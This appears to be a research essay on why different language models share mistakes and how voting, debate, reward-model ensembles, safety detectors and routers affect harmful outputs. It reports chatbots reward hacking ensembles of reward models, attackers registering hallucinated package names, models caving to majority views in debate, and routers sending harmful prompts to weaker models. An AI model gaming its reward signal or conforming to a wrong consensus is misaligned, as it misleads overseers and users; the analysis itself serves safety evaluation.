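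Some shared mistakes are dangerous even when the models make them on different requests. Models that write code sometimes tell the user to install a software package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can register the invented name and publish malware under it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 replies to programming questions from five models. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of each model's replies mentioned at least one non-existent package, and all five models invented the same 104 names. The models may have invented a name in reply to different questions, so this count doesn't show how often all five fail on the same question. But an attacker who registers one of those names can reach users of all five models, and checking that a second model has also suggested a package adds little protection. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had already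 hosted malware that the package registries later removed.

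## Why models share mistakes, and what shared training data explains

Whether a more varied panel would share fewer mistakes depends on what causes the shared mistakes. If two models fail together because one company built its product on the other's model, a third supplier's model may fail on different requests, but changing suppliers won't help when the cause is an ambiguous question. Spiro suggests three reasons why models from three companies made similar forecasting errors: overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback, and similar architecture (the design of the network). The correlation alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

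### Telling the causes apart

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. Pretraining on a huge collection of text produces a base model, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Two models can share either stage, and each possible cause of shared mistakes would lead to different results.

| Possible cause | Observation that would point to it |
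|---|---|
| Overlapping training text | Models trained from scratch on separate texts share fewer mistakes than models trained on the same text |
| A common base model | Versions of one base model share more mistakes than versions of two base models trained on the same text |
| Training on another model's outputs | A model repeats another's arbitrary mistakes, which appear nowhere in ordinary text |
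| Similar post-training | Two models' mistakes become more alike after post-training |
| Similar architecture | Changing the architecture but not the data makes mistakes less alike |
| Questions that are hard for everyone | Models fail on the same questions but give different wrong answers |

Difficulty explains why models fail on the same questions better than it explains why they give the same wrong answer. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) drew 200 answers per problem on two sets of maths problems. When the most frequent answer was wrong, it made up 65% to 87% of all wrong answers on the easier set, but only 20% to 63% on the harder one. Wrong answers therefore seem to vary more on harder problems. When several models failed the same problem in the easier set, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. They may have learned the mistake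 from a common source, but some mistakes, such as dropping a minus sign, are easy to make independently.

### Company, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues used a regression to look for causes in their leaderboard data. The regression estimates how much each feature of a pair of models matters when the other features stay the same. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often two models chose the same wrong option.

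| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On Hugging Face, where all the models are open, sharing both a company and an architecture adds about 14 points, almost three times as much as high accuracy does. On Helm, which includes many proprietary models, accuracy matters far more than the company. These features explain 34% of the variation between pairs of models on Hugging Face and 61% on Helm, so much of the variation has other causes.

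The regression doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because models with the same architecture often descend from the same base model too. Accuracy isn't itself a cause of shared mistakes, but accurate models may, for instance, have learned from more of the same text.

One pair of models in the Helm data suggests that a company's name is a poor guide to a model's origins. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 each got about 22% of the questions wrong, or roughly 3,100, and chose the same wrong option on all but about four of them. Their errors match even more closely than those of two Llama models, one of which Meta built from a close relative of the other. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the Google and Writer models. A common origin or a mistake in the leaderboard's records would explain the match, but it is hard to see how two separately trained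 models could come so close.

### Changing the architecture

Almost all large language models are transformers. The developer of the Falcon models also released one with a different architecture, called Mamba, so Goel and colleagues could compare the effects of architecture and developer. They measured similarity with κ, their metric for agreement beyond chance, before and after instruction tuning (post-training on example instructions and replies).

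| Pair | κ before instruction tuning | κ after |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). The results before instruction tuning support this conclusion, since the two Falcon models resembled each other more than they resembled other companies' models. After tuning, however, the Falcon transformer was more like Llama and Mistral than like Falcon Mamba. In every comparison, Falcon Mamba was also less than half as similar to the other companies' models as the Falcon transformer was. Architecture may therefore matter more than Goel and colleagues suggest,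 although one developer's models are a small sample and the two Falcons may have been trained on different text.

Post-training seems to have a larger effect. Similarity between models from different developers rose about four- to sevenfold after instruction tuning, perhaps because developers use similar instruction datasets. Some of that rise may reflect higher confidence instead of new shared mistakes, because κ is based on probabilities and rises when tuning makes two models assign more probability to a wrong answer they both already favored.

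### Agreement when there is nothing to know

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested whether models agree when no answer is correct. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told five open models from three families to respond to each string by choosing A, B, C or D. Agreement beyond chance was as high as 0.35 for some pairs. If both models used each letter equally often, a value of 0.35 would mean they chose the same letter 51% of the time, compared with 25% for independent guesses. The average across pairs was lower, and in two of the ten pairs both models came from the same developer.

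Models could share mistakes because they prefer particular answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked at which exam questions 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference among answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. But a fixed preference can't explain the random-string result, because Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used a measure that allows for how often each model picks each letter. Something in the strings must have pushed both models towards the same choice. One possibility is that a capital B in the string makes both models more likely to answer B. If each of the 94 printable ASCII symbols was equally likely to appear, about three quarters of the strings contained at least one capital A, B, C or D.

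Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the agreement to shared inductive biases, meaning tendencies that guide a model's response when the evidence doesn't determine the answer. Their result shows that shared facts can't be the only cause of correlation, but it doesn't rule out shared training text, which can teach habits as well as facts. Under either explanation, a panel of models that lack the relevant knowledge may still produce a majority answer that looks informed.

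### Training different models on the same data

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), researchers at two insurers, ran simpler experiments with much smaller models in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*. They trained several kinds of model on the same 2,000 photographs. The errors of two convolutional networks, a design suited to images, correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of the other models. Sharing training data was therefore not enough to make the models' errors strongly correlated.

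Correlations were more widespread among eight language models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on the same financial news. They attribute this to the models' shared transformer design. But the models had presumably also learned from much of the same web text during pretraining, which would explain the result equally well.

Another experiment shows that models trained on different data can still make similar errors. Li and colleagues trained eight models to predict California house prices and withheld a different piece of information from each. Four of the models made strongly correlated errors because they lacked only minor details, such as the age of the houses, and all still relied on location and income. Similarly, two language models could be trained on text that differs in millions of pages and still make the same mistake if both learned the relevant fact from the same few sources.

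Li and colleagues fine-tuned several base models for different tasks and found that a base model with few errors on one task usually had few on the others, so quality carries over from a base model to the models fine-tuned from it. But the fine-tuned models never faced the same inputs, so the experiment can't show whether models with a common base fail on the same inputs.

### Reward models as a test of shared pretraining

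The closest thing to a controlled test comes from reward models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Companies use these scores to train chatbots, and a chatbot can learn to exploit errors in the scores, which is called reward hacking. Averaging several reward models helps only if they don't all make the error the chatbot exploits.

For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of Google's T5 model at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting weights and which sample they saw of the same collection of web text, C4. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times to make reward models, so they could compare panels of five reward models from a single pretraining run with panels of five from separate runs.

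In one test, a single reward model or a panel of them picked the best of several candidate summaries of a Reddit post, and a larger reward model judged whether the choice beat a summary from the original summariser. The choice won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a panel whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% with a panel whose members also came from separate pretraining runs. The judge was trained on the same human preferences as the panels and might have shared their errors, but separate pretraining also did better when the judge was PaLM 2, a different Google model. On a task that rewarded factual accuracy, separate pretraining made little difference.

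Even the panels from separate runs didn't stop reward hacking. Chatbots trained to score well with such a panel began writing about half of their answers as lists. The human preferences behind the scores don't explain this, since lists made up only about 8% of both the answers people preferred and the answers they rejected. Summaries doubled in length when the panel scored them for quality, and left out numbers when it scored them for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues think that the reward models all mis-scored unfamiliar answers in the same way.

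The experiment shows that a common base model causes some shared errors, because using separate base models removed them. It can't show what caused the rest, because all the reward models still had the same architecture and were trained on the same human preferences and web collection.

Studies from 2026 add evidence but don't isolate the effect of training text. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school maths problems using the average score from four evaluator models, one each from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the average score kept rising. One of the evaluators was the model being trained, so the panel was less independent than four outside models would have been, but the three outside models didn't prevent the decline.

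According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), averaging n reward models shrinks the gap to the best achievable result in proportion to 1/√n, provided that their errors average out to zero. Models built from the same base model may not meet that condition, because their errors may lean in the same direction and so would not cancel out.

No one can detect a fully shared error from the judges' scores alone. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this by treating each score as true quality plus error. If five judges all give an answer 8 out of 10, its true quality may be 8 with no errors, or 5 with an error of +3 from every judge. In both cases the scores are identical and the judges show no disagreement. Only evidence from outside the panel can distinguish the two.

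For each of 120 maths problems, Afrin and Shihab also had five judges choose among 32 solutions written by a very weak model. Selecting by the judges' average score gave a correct solution for 10% of the problems, about 3 percentage points more than a typical single judge. A perfect selector would have reached 37%, so the judges together still missed the correct solutions to most of the problems that had one.

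### Why mixing families barely reduced shared errors

If a common origin causes some shared mistakes, pairing models from different families should help. In the true-or-false test by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing across families lowered the average error correlation, ρ, from 0.36 to 0.26, but cut the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim by less than one percentage point. The gain was small because, in the two-model formula, lowering ρ reduces only the overlap from correlated errors, not the overlap from chance.

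If two models each accept 21% of false claims, close to the average in this test, both would accept 4.4% of them by chance alone. A ρ of 0.36 adds 6.0 percentage points, for a total of 10.4%, while a ρ of 0.26 adds 4.3, for a total of 8.7%. Choosing models that each accept 18% of false claims, with ρ still at 0.36, would lower the total by about as much as reducing ρ to 0.26.

Two of the five families in the test had only one model each, so those models could appear only in mixed pairs. Both were less accurate than average, which made mixed pairs look worse. Gorbett and colleagues repeated the comparison with the other three families. The correlated part fell from 4.9% to 3.8%, the chance part rose from 4.9% to 5.1%, and the total still fell by only about one point. With another method of reading the models' activations, the total stayed at 8.4%. When both models in a pair also had to be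 of similar size, neither method showed a reliable benefit from mixing families.

Making models' errors independent could help much more with harmful outputs than with false claims, because harmful outputs are rarer. If two models each fail on 2% of requests, chance alone would make both fail on only 0.04%, but with a ρ of 0.36 both fail on 0.75%. Removing the correlation completely would therefore cut joint failures by about 95%, compared with 58% for the models that accept 21% of false claims. But using models from different families doesn't remove it completely. If ρ fell from 0.36 to 0.26, as it did for true-or-false claims, joint failures would fall only from 0.75% to 0.55%, and we are assuming that ρ would fall that much for harmful replies.

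### What a new supplier, new training text or outside evidence could fix

Using a model from a different supplier can remove faults that belong to one base model or one company's post-training, such as a planted backdoor. Such a model is also a stricter checker. When Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B mark answers without an answer key, it passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). But these benefits depend on the second supplier's model actually being different. A buyer can test this by comparing the two models' wrong answers, which would have exposed the near-identical pair on Helm.

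Training models on different text could remove mistakes that come from gaps or falsehoods in one collection. In the paracetamol example, if most web pages give the limit of eight tablets and few mention body weight, models from every company may leave out the warning about body weight. A model trained mainly on prescribing guides might include it. This effect is plausible but largely untested. Eisenstein and colleagues drew different samples from one collection, and Li and colleagues didn't pretrain language models. A proper test would be to pretrain otherwise identical models on separate collections and count the mistakes they share.

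Outside evidence can correct a shared mistake whatever its cause. The NHS page supplies the missing warning about weight, and a package registry shows whether a suggested package exists. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues expect combined models to become more truthful if they can use retrieval, software tools or human feedback. Another language model is a less reliable source of outside evidence. Afrin and Shihab compared the scores of two models from different families that weren't on their panel, and found correlations of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Reference material can also create shared mistakes, since every model that reads the same incorrect page may repeat its error.

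Some shared failures would remain even with all three remedies, because no supplier, training text or reference page can settle an ambiguous question or predict a truly random event. If a request gives no sign of its harmful purpose, every model is likely to treat it as harmless.

Looking up facts also does little to stop a model from helping with a request that it should refuse. Models learn to refuse mainly in post-training, so similar post-training is the most likely reason that different models comply with the same harmful request. However, the evidence that similar post-training makes models more alike comes from exam questions rather than harmful requests. If companies train their models on similar examples of what to refuse, the same unusual wording may get all of those models to comply. Adding a model from another company would then help only if that company had trained it to recognise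 harmful requests that the others miss.

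## Experiments that count harmful answers from voting and discussing models

If models share many of their mistakes, combining them can prevent only part of the harm. Two medical studies that counted harmful answers seem to disagree about how much. In the radiology test by Wind and colleagues, groups of three models that voted did no better on average than the best model in each group. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, councils of models that reviewed one another's answers gave harmful advice 12.5 to 16.5 percentage points less often than individual models.

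### Votes on radiology questions

Wind and colleagues used 200 text-only multiple-choice questions. Before any model answered, a radiologist marked every option that could plausibly lead to significant harm, delay or mismanagement if a doctor acted on it. Choosing one of these options counts as a high-risk error. One question describes a newborn with an underdeveloped right lung and an abnormal blood vessel in the chest, and the correct diagnosis is scimitar syndrome. Two of the wrong options are high-risk because they would lead to the wrong treatment. The third names an overlapping condition, so choosing it is an error but not a high-risk one.

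The researchers chose four voting groups of three models in advance: mid-sized models from different companies, high-capacity open models, three sizes of Qwen 3, and a mix of companies and sizes. Each model answered separately, and any option with at least two votes won. The models saw the question alone, with passages from the reference site Radiopaedia, or with a clinician's explanation plus one distracting sentence.

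Averaged over the twelve combinations of vote and condition, the votes made high-risk errors on 5.2% of questions, compared with 5.9% for the average member and 4.4% for the safest member. The vote did better than its safest member in one combination, by a single question, tied with it in four, and did worse in seven.

The gap between the votes and the safest members is less than two questions out of 200, so it doesn't prove that voting is worse. Wind and colleagues also picked the safest member separately for each condition, using the same questions, which a buyer could not do. For example, DeepSeek-R1 was the safest member of its trio with the question alone but the least safe with retrieved passages. If a buyer had picked the safest member of each trio from the question-alone results and kept it for the other two conditions, those four models would have made high-risk errors on 4.0% of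 questions, compared with 4.1% for the votes. Voting would have done about as well as a sensible choice of model, but would have needed three calls instead of one.

When models were given only the question, voting produced high-risk errors on 7.4% of questions, compared with an average of 12.0% across all 34 models in the study. About three quarters of that difference came from leaving weak models out, since the models that voted averaged 8.5% individually. Voting itself lowered the rate by only 1.1 percentage points.

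Asking one model the same question many times helped even less. Wind and colleagues took the majority answer from up to 20 attempts by each of eight models. When the models were given only the question, high-risk errors fell from 9.4% to 9.1%. Repetition can correct a mistake that a model makes occasionally, but not one it makes nearly every time.

When the models saw only the question, all three members of a vote chose the same wrong option on an average of 5.9% of questions. With retrieved passages, they did so on 6.5%. Wind and colleagues call this a new failure mode that voting introduces. That seems too harsh, since any of the three models would have made the same mistake alone, but voting does add misleading reassurance. About a third of the votes' wrong answers were unanimous without the passages, and about 45% were with them. The passages reduced the total number of errors, but a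 larger share of the remaining errors came without any disagreement to warn a user.

The votes also appear to make more confident, dangerous errors than their best members, but Wind and colleagues measured confidence differently for votes and single models. A single model that wavers between two options counts as confident only if about 90% of its repeated answers agree. A vote counts as confident if, on average across its members, more than 80% of each model's repeated answers agree, which is easier to reach.

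The error rates depend on who judges the risk. The first radiologist marked 33% of the options as high-risk, while a second, who hadn't seen the first one's labels, marked 69%. With the second set of labels, nearly every wrong answer might count as high-risk, so the comparison would be close to a comparison of overall accuracy. On overall accuracy, the votes averaged 0.9 percentage points below the most accurate model in each vote.

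### Councils on eye cases

The ophthalmology study used 100 written cases, which five eye specialists had created with a reference diagnosis and treatment plan for each. Its twelve models formed three councils of four. The flagship council consisted of Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, the fast council of cheaper models from the same four companies, and the open council of four Chinese open-weight models. Each council handled a case in three steps:

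1. Every member separately wrote a diagnosis, four alternative diagnoses and five steps for managing the patient.
2. Every member reviewed and ranked all four answers, including its own, without knowing which model had written which.
3. A chair, the member with the highest rank on a public leaderboard, read the answers and reviews and wrote the final answer.

Claude Opus 4.6, which was not a member of any council, compared each answer with the specialists' reference. It marked an answer as harmful if it recommended something unsafe, left out a necessary step, or gave a wrong diagnosis that would lead to harmful treatment. The councils gave harmful answers in 10%, 16% and 22% of cases, while their members averaged 22.5%, 31.8% and 38.5%.

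These are the reductions of 12.5 to 16.5 points that the study reports. But GPT-5.2 Pro alone gave harmful answers in 7% of cases, compared with 10% for the flagship council. That difference could be chance. GPT-5.2 alone gave harmful answers in 9% of cases, compared with 16% for the fast council. The 95% interval for that 7-point difference is 1.3 to 12.7 points, so the fast council probably did give harmful answers more often than GPT-5.2. The open council gave harmful answers in 22% of cases, compared with 28% for its safest member, Kimi K2.

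A second, stricter judge, o4-mini, found harm in 19%, 21% and 36% of the councils' answers, and in all three groups the safest member had a lower rate than the council. The two judges agreed on the safest member in the flagship and fast groups, where the GPT models had large leads. They disagreed in the open group, which suggests that which member ranks as safest depends partly on how the judge scores answers. When one judge's scores are used to choose the safest member and the other's to compare it with the council, the open council's harm rate is 5 or 9 points lower than the member's, depending on which judge is used for the choice. The flagship and fast councils' rates are still 3 to 8 points higher than their safest members'.

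### How much of the disagreement the baseline explains

The two studies use different headline baselines. The table shows both studies against both baselines, using the first judge's scores for the councils.

| System | Average member | Safest member | Combined system | Change from average member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology votes, question alone | 8.5% | 6.5% | 7.4% | −13% |
| Radiology votes, retrieved passages | 6.6% | 5.3% | 5.5% | −16% |
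| Radiology votes, explanation with distraction | 2.7% | 1.4% | 2.6% | −2% |
| Flagship council | 22.5% | 7% | 10% | −56% |
| Fast council | 31.8% | 9% | 16% | −50% |
| Open council | 38.5% | 28% | 22% | −43% |

In both studies, combined models were less harmful than their average member, but in five of the six rows they were no less harmful than their safest member. The published data therefore resolve most of the apparent conflict, but they don't explain why the councils roughly halved their members' average harm while the votes cut it by at most 16%.

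Discussion may work better than voting, but neither study tried both on the same answers. The councils also wrote free text, which gives a synthesis more to improve. They got only 18 diagnoses wrong but gave 48 harmful answers, so at least 30 of the harmful answers had a correct diagnosis, and the harm must have been in the treatment plan. A chair can add a missing step from one member's plan to another's, which a vote on fixed options can't do. The open council produced complete plans in 65% of cases, compared with 58% for its best member, so its chair probably combined useful parts of several answers.

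The members' quality also varied much more in the ophthalmology study. In the fast council, harm rates ranged from 9% for GPT-5.2 to 55% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Any method that favours better answers will look good against an average that includes such a weak member. Returning GPT-5.2's answer every time would have produced a harm rate 72% below the members' average. The high-capacity radiology trio's rates ranged only from 5.5% to 9.0% when given only the question, so there was less to gain from choosing between its members' answers.

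Comparing each chair's answer with the member answer that the reviewers ranked highest could separate these explanations. If the highest-ranked answers were equally safe, the benefit would come from identifying good answers rather than writing new ones. The study collected the rankings, so this comparison would require new scoring but no new answers from the models.

Wu and colleagues compared teams of models with the best single model, which is the harder baseline. They combined three frontier models in several ways: a model revised its own draft, a second model revised the first one's draft, or a final model merged separate answers. Some teams beat the best single model, but teams improved only when a strong model gave the final answer. Teams that mixed models from different companies did better than teams in which a company's models reviewed their own work.

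However, Wu and colleagues mainly scored the teams on a mixture of how many recommended actions were appropriate and how many necessary actions they included, weighted by severity, which isn't a count of harmful answers. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in their study, so a reviewer can raise the score considerably by adding missing steps. The eye councils had less room to add steps because their answers could list only five management steps, which may partly explain why omissions made up so much of the remaining harm.

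### What better evidence did for the same models

The largest improvement in the radiology study came from giving the models a short explanation by a clinician, not from combining them. Every model improved. Across all 34, the average rate of high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%, and accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1%.

Wind and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because the clinician knew the correct answer when writing the explanation. For one question about current guidelines for treating narrowed leg arteries, the correct option recommends two anti-clotting drugs after a stent, and the explanation states that guidelines recommend them. A real search system must find relevant material without knowing the answer, and may find irrelevant or misleading pages. Adding one distracting sentence to the explanations raised high-risk errors from 2.6% to 3.5%.

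Ordinary retrieval from Radiopaedia is a more realistic comparison. Among the models in the four votes, it reduced high-risk errors from 8.5% to 6.6%, while voting without retrieval reduced them to 7.4%. Using both retrieval and voting reduced them to 5.5%, so the two gains roughly added up. Retrieval helped somewhat more than voting, but far less than the clinician's explanations.

On two of the 200 questions, 22 of the 34 models still chose a high-risk option even after reading an explanation that supported the correct one. Voting among these models on those two questions would usually have returned a wrong answer.

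### Combined detectors of harmful content

Screening is a simpler task than giving medical advice, because the model only has to decide whether a text is harmful. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, built detectors that use a language model's internal activations instead of its written verdict. They made one detector from each of four small Qwen and Llama models, then trained a small network to combine the detectors' scores.

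Jiao and colleagues measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the detector flags. The best combination used three detectors and scored 87.7%, compared with 86.7% for the best single detector. But six of the eleven possible combinations scored lower than the best detector they contained. The average combination scored 86.5%, slightly below the best single detector.

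The detector built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was the second best alone, yet adding it to any combination of two or three others lowered the score. Mixing model families didn't clearly help either. Pairs from different families averaged 86.1% and pairs from the same family averaged 86.4%, although Jiao and colleagues write that mixed combinations tend to beat same-family pairs. Testing every combination and keeping the best could still raise the score by a point, but choosing it on the same test questions exaggerates the gain.

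A one-point gain in F1 is also weak evidence of better safety, because models with nearly equal F1 can miss very different shares of harmful requests. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compared its own screening model with several others. On harmful requests, Iris had an F1 of 88.8% and DeepSeek 88.5%. When the researchers set each model's threshold to flag no more than 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek only 46.6%.

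Such gaps between detectors can make a majority vote catch fewer harmful replies than the best detector alone. For replies that endanger children in non-sexual ways, Iris caught 94.9% at the same limit on false alarms, while the next two models each caught 42%. A majority vote would need at least one of the weaker models to flag a reply, so it could catch at most 84%. If the models missed replies independently, it would catch about 64%. A veto, which lets any one model block a reply, would catch at least 94.9%, but it could flag up to 15% of safe replies, depending on how much the three models' false alarms overlap.

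*Safety-Flag* provides a formula for deciding whether that is worthwhile:

cost per item = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of items that are harmful, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose 1% of replies contain this kind of harm and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. A veto then has to reduce the miss rate by about two percentage points for each point it adds to the false alarm rate. Iris misses 5.1% of the harmful replies, so even a veto that caught all of those misses could add no more than about 2.6 points of false alarms before it did more harm than good.

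When *Safety-Flag* applied the formula to single models, Qwen2.5-32B was best in most conditions, OLMo-2-7B when harmful items were rare, and Gemma-2-9B only when harmful items were common and missing them carried a high penalty. The best combination rule probably also depends on the conditions, so a company can't choose it from a published F1 score.

Screening models can also disagree because they enforce different policies. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) measured how much three of them agreed beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard scored 0.60 with each other, but Llama-Guard scored only 0.34 and 0.30 with them. Llama-Guard follows Meta's usage policy, which emphasizes privacy and intellectual property. In a majority vote, the other two could overrule it on those subjects even when it applied that policy correctly. A veto would block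 anything that any of the three policies forbids.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses a combined detector to grade other companies' models. According to *AILuminate* (2025), it chose its combination rule mainly to miss as few violations as possible and to give repeatable results. It keeps the exact rule secret so that developers can't tune their models to get a perfect score, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how the rule balances missed violations against false alarms.

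### How discussion spreads a mistake

In the paracetamol example, only model C warns about body weight. If the three models discuss the question, C reads two confident explanations that eight tablets is the official limit. Both are correct but leave out body weight, and C may drop its warning to agree with them. A majority vote would have excluded the warning even without the discussion. But a system that asks a pharmacist whenever the models disagree would have caught the problem, and it will miss it if C drops the warning, because the models then agree.

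In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety. Three copies of one small open model answered each question, then read one another's answers and revised their own over three rounds. As a control, three copies revised their answers the same number of times without seeing one another's. The researchers repeated the experiment with three different models.

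Debate was 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a vote on the first answers, though the smallest of these gains could be due to chance. But all three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more often after debate than in the control. A system that answers only when its models agree would therefore give more wrong answers if they debated first.

The debates mostly strengthened whatever view was already ahead. When the copies began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, they settled on the original majority answer in 73% to 83% of cases. In a longer, twelve-round experiment, 94% to 99% of the groups that started divided became unanimous, compared with about 36% in the control. By then, three debating copies were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, compared with 1.7 to 2.1 for the control groups. The debate figure implies a correlation of at least 0.9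 between the debating copies' errors.

The copies often switched answers before working through the question again. Batra and colleagues took models that were about to switch and made them answer immediately after reading the others' messages. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of the switches had already happened by that point, compared with 22% in the control. When such a model then writes out its reasoning, it is often only justifying an answer it has already chosen, although the reasoning may look like an independent check.

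The arguments in the messages had about twice as much influence as the answers themselves, so a wrong answer with a persuasive explanation is especially likely to spread. Models changed their answers more when told that another model had a strong record on similar questions than when told it was a professor. A product that tells its models which of them is most reliable would therefore give that model's mistakes extra weight.

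These were small models, and copies of one model share more mistakes than models from different companies. Mixing models doesn't remove the problem, though. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that debate could reduce accuracy over time even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because models gave up correct answers to agree with others.

Debate is most useful when it overturns a shared mistake. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that such reversals were uncommon but contributed more to accuracy than any other kind of change. Weaker models judged the quality of arguments poorly, which makes these reversals less likely. The same weakness may explain why the teams in Wu and colleagues' study needed a strong final reviewer.

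### When the best member is in the minority

Members of the eye councils never revised their answers, but the chair could still adopt a majority's mistake. Its instructions were to include points the members agreed on and to favour higher-ranked answers where they disagreed. Systems like these, in which one model combines several models' answers, are often called mixtures of agents.

The fast council avoided only one of the harmful answers that GPT-5.2 gave, and it gave harmful answers in eight cases where GPT-5.2 had been safe. According to the study's case-by-case totals, Claude Haiku 4.5 had given a harmful answer in all eight of those cases, Grok 4 Fast in at least five and Gemini 3 Flash in at least four. On average, at least two of the other three members had already given a harmful answer. The four cases in which the flagship council did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro show the same pattern.

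The same process improved on the answers of weak members. The fast council avoided 39 of Claude Haiku's 55 harmful answers and added none. It therefore gave far fewer harmful answers than Haiku, its worst member, but more than GPT-5.2, its best. A company that could only afford a model like Haiku would have been much safer with the council, but one that already had GPT-5.2 would have been better off using it alone.

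### One misinformed member, or several

Models can also bring false information into a discussion unintentionally. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave some participants in a debate misleading passages and measured the effect on the group's accuracy. It tested Llama 3.3, GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS.

| Change in the group's accuracy, in percentage points | Llama 3.3 | GLM-4.7 | GPT-OSS |
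|---|---|---|---|
| One misinformed member | −4.2 | −6.3 | −6.0 |
| Three misinformed members | −17.0 | −23.3 | −21.2 |
| One correctly informed member | +4.7 | +3.4 | +3.9 |
| Three correctly informed members | +5.8 | +5.2 | +8.1 |

One misinformed member did some damage, but three did 3.5 to 4 times as much, measured in wrong answers rather than harmful ones. With one, the other members often did not adopt the false information. With three, the false answer had several supporters from the start, much as it would if several models had learned the same misconception in training. The misinformed members were not trying to mislead the others. A member controlled by an attacker could tailor its arguments to the others' objections and might do more damage.

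Correct information needed fewer supporters. One well-informed member produced 48% to 81% of the gain from three. This gives a company that has its models discuss their answers a reason to give them different sources instead of the same search results. If only one model finds the right page, the group can still get much of the benefit.

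## Experiments on routers

A router sends each request to only one model, so the other models cannot correct its mistakes as they can in a vote or discussion. The system's safety therefore depends on which requests go to which model.

### The harm arithmetic of routing

A routed system's failure rate is the average of its members' failure rates, weighted by the share of requests that each member receives:

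system failure rate = s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ + …

Here s₁ is the share of requests that go to the first member, and h₁ is its failure rate on those requests. That rate can differ greatly from its failure rate on all requests, because a router doesn't assign requests at random.

Suppose a product receives 1,000 harmful requests among its ordinary traffic. An expensive, careful model would comply with 2% of them and a cheap model with 20%. To save money, the company uses a router that sends the 70% of all traffic that looks easiest to the cheap model. Most of the harmful requests are short and simply worded, so 900 of them go to the cheap model. The system complies with 900 × 20% + 100 × 2% = 182 harmful requests. If the router instead chose 70% of requests at random for the cheap model, the system would comply with 146 at the same cost. The careful model alone would comply with 20.

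A better router might recognise most harmful requests and send 900 of them to the careful model. The system would then comply with 38, far fewer than with random assignment but almost twice as many as the careful model alone. A router can beat the careful model only if it sends the cheap model requests on which the cheap model is safer. If 15 of the careful model's 20 failures concerned counterfeit medicines, and the cheap model refused every request on that subject, a router that sent only those requests to the cheap model would cut the total to five.

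Bhatti and Vaddina, whose study *False Floors* (2026) is the most detailed test of routing for safety, express the comparison with a fixed model as an identity:

excess harm = share of requests diverted × average harm added per diversion

A diversion is a request that the router sends to a model other than the fixed one. The two systems give the same answer on all other requests, so the whole difference between them comes from diversions. In the example, the cost-saving router diverts 90% of harmful requests from the careful model, and each diversion raises the chance of a harmful reply by 18 percentage points. The excess is therefore 16.2 points, or 162 of the 182 failures. If diversions reduce harm on average, the excess is negative and routing makes the system safer.

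The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) notes that users can sometimes influence which model a router picks. A company therefore doesn't fully control the share of queries each model receives.

### Routers that favour the weaker model

The cost-saving router in the example resembles some real ones. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) tested three open-source routers that chose between GPT-4o and the much weaker Mistral-7B. The routers had learned from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. These votes are meant to show when a request needs the stronger model. Of 50 plainly harmful prompts, one router sent 4% to GPT-4o, another sent 8%, and the third sent 48%.

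Mistral-7B complied with all of these prompts and GPT-4o with none, so each system's failure rate equals the share of prompts it sent to Mistral. The three systems would have complied with 96%, 92% and 52% of the prompts, compared with 50% if a coin toss had chosen the model and 0% for GPT-4o alone.

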